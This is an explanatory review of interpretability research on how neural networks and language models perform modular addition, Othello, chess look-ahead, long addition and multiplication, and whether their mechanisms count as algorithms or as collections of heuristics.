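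In the Clock method, the network adds the two angles. In the Pizza method, it averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, the position of 2. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 30°, which also doubles to 60°, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle.

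This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, though the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close enough to cause errors. The two methods therefore give different scores for a candidate c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

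Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The standard network's scores for correct answers depended much less on a − b than the constant-attention network's did, as expected from the Clock method.

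The constant-attention network made up for the Pizza method's weakness by running several imperfect copies of it at once. It got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not always opposite on another. This combination is again hard to classify as either a bag of heuristics or an algorithm, since each copy applies the same general method to every pair of numbers but gets most of the sums wrong on its own.

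Many other networks fitted neither description. Zhong and colleagues found that the number vectors formed neat circles in only about a third of their one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers roughly along a line, and others along a three-dimensional curve. They left these networks for future work, so the best-understood examples of modular addition may not be typical.

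In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, including those in two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. If a network had already added the angles, these inputs should form a circle. In both models they formed a filled disc, as averaging the two positions would produce. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

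Their evidence is strong for that stage of the network, but it doesn't fully explain why the two models' final scores depend so differently on a − b. Two networks could start from the same disc and process it differently afterwards. The result also makes it doubtful that the name "Clock" fits larger models. Circles in GPT-J and a sum with the right trigonometric form don't show that the model multiplies coordinates as the Clock method requires.

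### An approximate Chinese remainder procedure

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general plan based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, dividing the answer by each number leaves remainders that together identify it.

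Take 50 + 51 modulo 91, which is 101 − 91 = 10. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the sum can be split into two smaller ones:

- Modulo 7, the numbers 50 and 51 leave remainders 1 and 2, so the answer leaves remainder 3. The candidates are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
- Modulo 13, they leave remainders 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer leaves remainder 10. The candidates are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

Only 10 is on both lists. A network could find it with one group of neurons for remainders modulo 7 and another for remainders modulo 13. Each group raises the score of every number on its list, and the correct answer is the only number whose score both groups raise. The network then has to recognise 7 + 13 = 20 classes of number rather than 91 separate answers.

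A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split like this, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate classes instead. Suppose a neuron's response follows a wave with six cycles. Over 66 numbers, the wave repeats exactly every 11, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 11, 22 and the other multiples of 11. Over 67 numbers, a prime, the wave repeats every 11.17, and the response is 1 at 0, about 0.996 at 11 and 0.98 at 22. The neuron still responds most strongly to a regularly spaced set of numbers, though the set no longer matches an exact remainder. The sum of several such waves with different frequencies is largest at the correct answer.

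McCracken and colleagues also prove a bound on how many frequencies this requires. If a network picks m frequencies at random from those available for modulus n and gives them equal weight, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 10,000. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus n, and the number in trained networks grew in roughly the same way. A lookup table for the same problems grows with n². This is good evidence that the plan is compact, although McCracken and colleagues don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, which also affects the size of the mechanism.

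To test the plan, they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers and many training settings. Accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent. In deeper transformers, the fit needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b, so the later layers of these networks don't all work in the same way. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact classes, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

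McCracken and colleagues call the plan an "abstract algorithm" and compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. In an appendix, however, they place it at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why, not how. If the networks match only at that level, they could still use different algorithms, and Zhong and colleagues' original conclusion could stand. But the plan also covers how a network does modular addition. The network splits the sum into a few periodic parts, finds an approximate answer to each and combines the answers by adding scores. Marr would probably have counted those representations and steps as part of the algorithm, and left details such as the type of attention to the implementation or to a more specific algorithm. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how much detail an algorithm must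 specify.

### Othello

Modular addition has an obvious compact solution, so networks may be more likely to learn a compact mechanism for it than for most tasks. Board games involve many local cases and are perhaps closer to language in that respect. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

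OthelloGPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It predicts legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, although it never receives the board or the rules. Linear probes can read the state of each square from its residual stream almost perfectly if they label discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move. Changing the residual stream along the probes' directions changes which moves the model predicts.

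*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the training data excluded every game that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. The model still predicted legal moves in those games. This rules out a lookup table of whole games, but a bag of heuristics could produce the same result, because small patterns of discs recur in games the model has never seen.

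In 2024, researchers studying how OthelloGPT works out the state of the board concluded that it probably uses many independent rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of these rules in full. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 421 in layer 1 shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule makes sense because the player who has just moved is the next player's opponent, and a capture along that row would give the opponent those squares. It can be wrong, for instance when the move to A4 captured discs in a different direction, and other parts of the network then have to outweigh it.

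The rule in neuron 421 applies only to these squares, whereas a compact algorithm would use one rule for capturing discs everywhere on the board. The 2024 researchers also saw the model's estimate of a square's state rise and fall repeatedly over the first few layers, as it might if the model were combining many partly reliable rules. In later layers they found neurons that detect patterns making one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and these neurons detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a large collection of local rules, but they said they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside them.

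Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. They trained small decision trees, each using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the activation of every MLP neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons. This is evidence that the rules describe what these neurons contribute. However, the trees explained less of the variation for more than half of the neurons in the layer, and they can't represent rules with more than four conditions.

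They also checked whether the neurons for a specific pattern affect only the moves that the pattern makes legal. For example, a move to one square might be legal because of a diagonal in some positions and because of a row in others. Removing the neurons for the diagonal should hurt the prediction only in the first case. The table shows the percentage of cases in which removal cut the move's probability to a small fraction of its original value. It leaves out squares near the centre, where the results were weaker.

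| Move's probability falls below | Removed pattern makes the move legal | Another pattern makes it legal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of original | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| 5% of original | 23.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% of original | 34.4 | 7.9 |

The effect was clearly selective, but in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the neurons thought to make the model treat it as legal. Singh and colleagues infer that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

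One candidate for a shared mechanism comes from Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025). According to Singh and colleagues, it identifies circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. They describe these circuits as global and not based on rules, so their method would miss them. Such a mechanism would compute for many squares what the 2024 account attributes to separate local rules. The two could also coexist, with local neurons producing quick estimates that the shared circuits correct.

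The representation of the board also looks more unified than the word "bag" suggests. Singh and colleagues trained probes for the board on layer 5 and removed the directions the probes used. New probes trained on what was left did no better than guessing. The model therefore seems to keep a single linearly readable copy of the board at that layer, which the rules for legal moves can use. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also reports common structure among the directions for different squares and colours, which separate probes for each square do not capture. These results show that the rules form at least two stages, with the board as the intermediate result. They do not show that the model works out the board with a compact procedure, since dozens of unrelated rules could together produce one well-organised representation.

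### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is better for separating heuristics from calculation, because in some positions the best move looks bad unless the player considers what comes next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used such positions to study the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network, which is not a language model, receives the board directly and scores possible moves in a single forward pass. The paper studied it without the program's usual search through future positions.

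"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests a chess network on tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play. Using activation patching, the study found that changing the network's activations at the destination squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of the first move. This would not be expected if the network chose its move only from features of the current board. The study also found attention that connects these squares, and switching off a single attention weight noticeably reduced the network's preference for the correct move.

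These results are evidence against an account based only on simple heuristics, at least for the selected positions. The researchers did not determine how the network implements look-ahead or how it combines look-ahead with heuristics in ordinary positions. They also examined only one line of play at a time, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives as a search program does.

Two later studies give a more mixed picture. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. The same internal mechanisms seem to serve different future moves, as one would expect of an algorithm, but the network's behaviour varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the original experiments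 on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the solution and then drop it, and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead that is working normally. If so, a wrong move is poor evidence that the network lacks a look-ahead method, just as Llama's wrong month was poor evidence that it had failed to add.

### Which conditions favour which mechanism

In modular addition, the best-supported condition for learning a general method is pressure to keep the weights small. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step of training. With less weight decay, the network took much longer to generalise, and without it or a similar restraint, the network never did. This pressure favours the general method because it achieves the same results with smaller weights than memorising the answers. Barez and colleagues report that this account of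 grokking, as competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, correctly predicted that a network can lose its general method if training continues on too few examples. A small enough set can be memorised with smaller weights than the general method needs.

More data therefore favours the general method. Each new example gives a memorising network more to store, but a general method that already covers it needs no change. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on enough of the possible pairs, its results on training and test pairs improved together, with no long period of memorisation.

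Architecture also affects the result, mainly by determining which general method the network learns. When Zhong and colleagues increased the influence of attention, networks changed from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour, and wider networks changed at a higher level of attention. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed number vectors use every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or letting training adjust the number vectors reduced this to a handful. Random starting weights determine the finer details. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of training, that the frequency with the best combination of initial strength and alignment comes to dominate each neuron.

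*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that although waves can represent modular addition, training won't necessarily produce them. It tries to derive their emergence from statistics of the training examples. The networks that Zhong and colleagues couldn't explain are another reason not to assume that training always leads to a neat solution.

One experiment suggests that the training objective affects how clearly a network trained on Othello represents the board. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each move partly to help predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared this with "myopic" training, which adjusts it only to predict the next move. The myopic network represented the board much less clearly, but it also trained less stably and performed worse, so the weaker representation may partly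 reflect a worse model overall. Language models are trained in the ordinary way, which may lead them to keep intermediate results that later predictions can share.

Applying these findings to arithmetic in language models involves some guesswork. Ordinary text probably contains small sums far more often than large ones, so a model would benefit from memorising 6 + 9 but not 347 + 415. A shared mechanism should become more useful as addition appears in more settings, such as dates, prices and code. Together, these pressures would produce memorised parts inside a more general method, and Haiku's table of digit pairs looks like such a part. Othello would allow a cleaner test because researchers control the data. They could train networks of several sizes on different numbers of games, with and without strong weight decay, and check whether the networks still use different neurons to apply the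 capture rule on neighbouring rows.

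## Limits of a fixed number of layers, and the errors models make

A language model could in principle add exactly in one forward pass, even though the pass has the same number of layers for every sum. Column addition takes one step per digit, but computer chips add exactly by working out the carries in parallel, and a network could use the same method. The fixed number of layers therefore doesn't by itself show that models have to rely on heuristics.

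### Adding without waiting for the carry

When 4,768 and 3,235 are added column by column, the units add up to 13, so 1 is carried to the tens. This raises the tens from 9 to 10, so 1 is carried to the hundreds, which also rise from 9 to 10, and 1 is carried to the thousands. The first digit of the answer, 8,003, therefore depends on the units digits of the two numbers.

A carry-lookahead adder avoids this delay by working out what each column would do with a carry before knowing whether one will arrive. Chips do this in binary, but the logic is the same in decimal:

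- If a column's digits add up to 10 or more, it sends a carry whatever happens.
- If they add up to 8 or less, it blocks any carry.
- If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on whatever it receives.

All the columns can get their labels at once. Here the labels are block, pass, pass and send, from thousands to units. Neighbouring columns then merge into groups. A group takes the left column's label, or the right column's if the left is "pass". The tens and units merge into "send", so a carry reaches the hundreds. Merging the hundreds into that group also gives "send", so a carry reaches the thousands. Every column can then add any incoming carry at the same time, which gives 8, 0, 0 and 3.

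The groups can double in size with each round of merging, so four digits need two rounds and 1,000 digits need only ten. A carry-select adder instead adds the left halves twice, getting 79 for 47 + 32 without a carry and 80 with one. The right halves, 68 + 35, make 103, which produces a carry, so the adder picks 80 and again gets 8,003.

### Shortcuts that networks can learn

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can speed up a much larger class of step-by-step procedures in this way. They studied machines with a finite number of states, where a fixed rule δ determines each new state from the previous state and the next input:

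q(t) = δ(q(t − 1), input(t))

When adding two numbers, the state is the carry, 0 or 1, and the inputs are the column labels. A network can avoid following the state step by step by merging neighbouring inputs into one combined effect, as the lookahead adder does. For any such machine, the number of layers a transformer needs grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps, and for many machines it doesn't grow at all. The machine that tracks the carry is one of these, because an attention head only has to find the nearest column to the right whose digits don't add up to 9. That column determines whether a carry arrives.

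Some machines are harder to simulate, such as one that tracks the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements. A model with a fixed number of layers can't simulate them on inputs of every length, unless two classes of problem that computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same.

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 inputs. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs got over 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences for every machine. The networks saw at most a million of more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so they could not have memorised them all.

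These shortcuts were much less reliable outside the training range. For one machine, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, accuracy fell when 1s were rarer or more common than in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counts the 1s and then converts the count to odd or even, and that this conversion fails for counts it rarely saw in training. If so, the shortcut combines a general method, counting, with something like a lookup table. A recurrent network, which updates its state after every input, stayed perfectly accurate in these tests.

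The same restriction applies to language models that track a changing state. OthelloGPT, for example, tracks the board through games of up to 60 moves with only eight layers, so it must process many moves in parallel.

### What each mechanism predicts

The number of layers doesn't rule out an exact method, so the pattern of a model's errors is more informative. The following predictions apply to answers given in a single forward pass.

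| Mechanism | Size of errors | Long carry chains | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No arithmetical pattern | No harder than other sums | No stored answer |
| Bag of heuristics | Often a round amount, such as 10 or 100 | Hard, because the answer is close to a round number | Rough size and last digit mostly right, middle digits wrong |
| Column procedure | A round amount when it drops a carry | Fail when the chain needs more steps than there are layers | Fail in the same way, but only if the carry chain is too long |

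The second column helps distinguish a table from the other mechanisms but does little to distinguish those mechanisms from each other. Carry chains are more useful for that. In 4,768 + 3,235, the chain puts the answer just above 8,000, so a small error in estimating the answer can change the first digit.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested carry chains in Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time from the left, so they must choose the hundreds digit before writing the rest. The researchers propose that these models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so a carry is certain. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the ones column and the model would have to guess.

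They tested this with five sets of 100 sums. The table gives the percentage of sums for which each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
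| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma struggled only when the tens digits added up to 9, as the proposal predicts. Linear probes gave similar results. While these models were producing the hundreds digit, the probes recovered the units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, against about 10 per cent by chance, and did notably better on the tens digit.

A model that guessed would be right half the time on the last two types of sum, but the two models were right 71 to 86 per cent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the heuristic should get 97.4 per cent of first digits right overall, close to what the models achieved, but they treat the 19 possible column totals as equally common. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs in a tenth of cases, and guessing on those would give an overall accuracy of 95 per cent. The models therefore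 seem to have some information about the units.

An estimate of the whole sum, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would explain this at least as well. When the tens digits add up to 9, the answer is at most 10 below or 8 above a multiple of 100, so an estimate that is off by a few units would often get the hundreds digit right, but not always. If the model looks one column ahead, 140 + 250 = 390 and 149 + 250 = 399 should be equally hard, but if it estimates the whole sum, it should fail more often on the second.

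Llama 3 writes three digits per token, which explains why it had no trouble with these sums. It handles carry chains within one token very well, so one-column lookahead can't describe all of its arithmetic. On six-digit sums, however, it has to write the first three digits before the last three, and it showed the same weakness. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds.

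Adding more numbers makes carries harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and nine of the 37 possible column totals leave it uncertain. When the prompt was the addition problem alone, the three models got 93 to 99 per cent of answers right for two numbers but 38 to 60 per cent for four. First-digit accuracy in Mistral and Gemma fell roughly as the heuristic predicts, although both did worse than predicted when adding eight or more numbers.

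One-column lookahead is a heuristic because it ignores part of the information the answer depends on. A carry-lookahead adder would produce the same results if it labelled the columns but never merged the labels. The same errors could therefore come from a shallow rule or from an exact procedure that stops too early.

### Long sums in larger models

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in much larger models. The study asked seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of equal length and write just the answer. There were 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100 per cent on longer numbers for every system except a version of Gemini that could run code. That version still sometimes failed to use the code or miscopied its result.

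Two types of error accounted for 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88 per cent of Claude's and 63 per cent of GPT-5's. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one had shifted sideways, for example treating 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a "close carry" error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or doesn't carry when it adds up to 10.

Close carry errors are evidence against a column adder that drops carries at random, which would fail as easily on a total of 15 as on a total of 10. They fit a method that judges each carry from approximate information. For several models, the errors also seemed largely independent. If a model fails on each close carry with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

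(1 − p)ⁿ

A 75-digit sum typically has about 15 close carries, so a failure rate of 1 per cent on each would reduce accuracy to 86 per cent (0.99^15). This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B especially well, but several other models were more accurate at the last close carry than it predicts.

Digit misalignment seems to depend partly on the tokenizer. GPT-5's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. The model was more accurate when no digits were left over. In this type of error, the model fails to find the right digits to add, which is a separate problem from adding them.

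Bie and colleagues conclude that the models haven't learned a reliable implementation of addition. That describes the models' performance well, but the study is weaker evidence about what happens in one forward pass. A 75-digit answer takes many passes, and the study doesn't separate immediate answers from those that followed hidden reasoning.

### Why a small transformer fails at multiplication

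Multiplication is a clearer test of whether models fail because of their architecture or their training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, it got about 81 per cent of the individual digits right but about 1 per cent of the whole products, and a 12-layer network did no better.

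The middle digits were the problem. Let a(i) and b(j) be the digits of the two numbers, counting from 0 at the units. The running total for column k is

total(k) = carry(k − 1) + the sum of all products a(i) × b(j) with i + j = k

Each digit of the answer is the remainder when its column's total is divided by 10, and the quotient is carried to the next column. The thousands column adds four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest one.

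Bai and colleagues trained the same small network again on examples that included the intermediate steps, and removed eight tokens of those steps after each pass through the data. By the end, the network had to give the product directly, and it got all 1,000 test problems right. Its first attention layer collected pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer fetched the pairs it needed for each digit of the answer. The network also represented digits with Fourier features of periods 2, 5 and 10.

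A simpler change was almost as effective. The researchers used no written working but gave the network an additional training goal, to make the running total readable from two attention heads, and its accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The architecture was therefore capable of the task, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights.

The title overstates this result, since Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also disagrees with their diagnosis. It argues that distant digits matter only because the text puts them in a single line. With the digit products arranged in a two-dimensional grid, a procedure that repeatedly combines neighbouring cells needs only 321 parameters. This algorithm is very compact,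 but it relies on repeating a step, which a fixed stack of layers can't do indefinitely.

### What written working changes

When a model writes out its working, it runs a new forward pass for every token, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. In column addition, each step needs only two digits and a carry, so one pass has to do little more than look up a small sum. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down each state and rely mainly on recent text, they stayed perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training.

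*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the most recent test of this on frontier models. Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, 20 at each length, with up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and the answer. He doesn't mention giving them any tools. The table shows how many problems some of the models solved.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits (of 20) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products, 20 digits (of 20) | All (of 220) |
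|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 121 |

The best models now add long numbers very reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol got only one of 20 sums of 1,000 digits wrong, across a total of 20,000 columns. Many failures by weaker models came from running out of tokens, as did nine of Gemini's 13. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude looked like normal, complete answers but had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits. Hundreds of wrong digits suggest that the model lost track of its position in the numbers, because an error in one column usually affects only a few digits.

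Mohsenvand gave each model one attempt per problem, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Bie and colleagues tested older models with a different prompt, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much models have improved. Because Mohsenvand graded only final answers, the results don't show that the models used the school procedure.

Writing out the steps doesn't help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 problems without doing so and only 3 when it did, because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

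Mohsenvand then used that small model to show how little each step requires. He trained a small set of additional weights to read an image of three cells at a time. For addition, the cells hold a carry and two digits, and the model outputs the column's total. The carry cell has two possible values and each digit cell has 11, counting blanks, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. Subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots and greatest common divisors bring the number of possible inputs to 2,446. The model learned all 2,446 and solved all 220 problems.

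Each forward pass here works as a lookup table, but the whole system follows an exact algorithm for numbers of any length. Much of that algorithm is in an ordinary program that lays out the digits, moves from column to column and records the results. A model that writes its own working has to do these jobs itself, and in doing them it can make errors such as misalignment even if its digit sums are all correct.

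### What success and failure can show

A network could have an exact method for numbers of up to three digits and still fail on longer ones because its number vectors, tokenizer or layers can't handle them. Similarly, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can have an algorithm for addition even though it can't show the sum of two nine-digit numbers. Failures within the network's range are also ambiguous, because the error may come from a step other than the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, computed the right sum but named the wrong month.

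Correct answers can also mislead. A lookup table would be perfect on every sum it covers, and the networks that probably counted 1s looked almost perfect until the counts changed. Mohsenvand proves a more general limit for models that can read their earlier steps, as they do in written working. For any finite set of tests, he constructs a model that passes all of them but fails on a longer problem. One attention head in this model favours a wrong answer, and its influence grows with the length of the text, but it only becomes strong enough to change the answer on problems longer than any in the tests. His own system avoids this because each step uses only its three cells as input, so checking all 2,446 inputs covers every length if the surrounding program is correct. The proof shows that such hidden failures are possible, but not how common they are in trained models.

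Carry chains could provide stronger behavioural evidence about a single forward pass. Suppose a model with 32 layers must give only the first digit of the sum of two 60-digit numbers, with no reasoning beforehand. If the 58 columns between the first and the units each add up to 9, the first digit depends on whether a carry from the units passes through all of them. A model that got this digit right far more often than chance, both with and without a carry from the units, could not be passing the carry along one column per layer. It would need a parallel method, and activation patching on the units digits could show how their information reaches the answer.

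## When a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm

A model that got long carry chains right in one forward pass would have an exact parallel method, which almost anyone would call an algorithm. Whether range rules and digit tables also count depends on how "algorithm" is defined. The standard definition in computer science requires very little. Stricter tests come from the philosophy of mind, the theory of causal models and information theory, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion about arithmetic in language models.

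### The textbook definition

The computer scientist Donald Knuth gives the standard definition at the start of *The Art of Computer Programming*. An algorithm is a finite set of rules that gives a sequence of operations for solving a type of problem, and it has five features:

- Finiteness: it always stops after a finite number of steps.
- Definiteness: every step specifies exactly what to do in each case.
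- Input: it takes zero or more quantities from specified sets.
- Output: it produces one or more quantities that have a specified relation to the inputs.
- Effectiveness: a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out each operation exactly and in a finite time.

Knuth's main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The method divides the first number by the second. If the remainder is zero, the second number is the answer. Otherwise, the second number replaces the first, the remainder replaces the second, and the method repeats. For 119 and 544, this gives 17. A cooking recipe usually lacks definiteness. An instruction to add a dash of salt, for example, doesn't specify where the salt should go.

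A weighted vote of fixed rules has all five features. The procedure is to check each rule against the problem, add its strength to the score of every number it favours, and give the number with the highest score. The order of the rules doesn't matter because the totals will be the same. But a lookup table also has all five features, with a single step, and so does the full list of a model's weights with instructions for multiplying and adding them layer by layer. Knuth notes that operations on numbers with infinitely many decimal places would not be effective, but a computer stores weights with limited precision, so a person with enough time could do the arithmetic.

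Any computation that runs on a computer and stops meets the definition of an algorithm, so the definition can't separate one account of a model from another. It is more useful for judging whether a description specifies an algorithm. The published labels for Llama 3's heuristic neurons do not yet do so, because they don't specify how strongly each rule counts, so nobody could calculate 226 − 68 from them alone.

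Knuth treats speed, simplicity and elegance as qualities of a good algorithm, not as part of the definition. People who deny that a language model uses an algorithm to add numbers seem to mean that it lacks a good algorithm in this sense, one that is short and general.

### One mechanism for many cases

The philosopher Gareth Evans (1981), in *Reply: Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, imagined a language with 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. For example, one sentence combines a name for John with a predicate meaning "is bald". One speaker might understand the language through 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Another might have 20, one for each name and one for each predicate, and combine them. In conversation, the two speakers would seem to know the same things.

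Evans thought there was still a fact about which description fitted a speaker. Crispin Wright (1986) explains that, on this view, a theory of what speakers know has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind their dispositions. How speakers lose and gain understanding is evidence of that structure. A speaker who combines parts and forgets the name for John stops understanding ten sentences at once, while a speaker with 100 dispositions can lose any one of the ten alone. If both learn a new name from a single sentence, only the speaker who combines parts will immediately understand the other nine sentences that contain it.

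Martin Davies, another philosopher, turned this into a condition on mechanisms, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. A system is causally systematic relative to a pattern in its inputs and outputs if one component "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". For example, if one component mediates a model's answers to many sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is, changing it should change all the answers. If the model has memorised each sentence separately, changing one entry should affect only one answer. Ablation and patching can therefore test whether a network has a common component, much as forgetting does for Evans's speakers.

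In arithmetic, the useful pattern "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" covers 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A full table would have a separate entry for each of the 100, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that applies to all of them. The detailed interventions covered only one sum and one citation. A full version of Evans's test would suppress the 6 + 9 feature and run all 10,000 sums. The model should then get the last digit wrong on those 100 sums, and on the 100 with the numbers reversed if the feature ignores order, but not on the others.

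The heuristic neurons in Llama 3 also meet the criterion, relative to their own patterns. The group of neurons for answers from 150 to 180, for example, is a common factor in thousands of problems. Removing such groups reduced accuracy mostly on the problems they cover. Accuracy on those problems was only partly lost, much as a speaker who forgets one word can still partly understand a sentence that contains it.

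Whether a set of neurons passes therefore depends heavily on the choice of pattern. The neurons that Llama models share between symbols, word problems and code pass when the patterns are formats, but they may fail when the patterns are last digits. Someone who claims that a model has a particular algorithm should name in advance the patterns that the algorithm would treat alike, then test them.

Even so, the test can be too easy to pass. In Llama 3, a single attention head copies the first number to the "=" sign for all four operations. Removing such a head would damage many answers even if the rest of the network were a lookup table, because a lookup table also needs inputs. Swapping one value for another is more informative than removing a component. The swap of digit features in Haiku's citation example passes this stricter test, because a component that only carried inputs would not be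 expected to change just the last digit of the year.

The test can also be too hard to pass if a network has backups, like the six neurons that make Llama 3.1 produce a vowel after "an". Removing whole groups of backups solves this, but researchers must first identify the groups.

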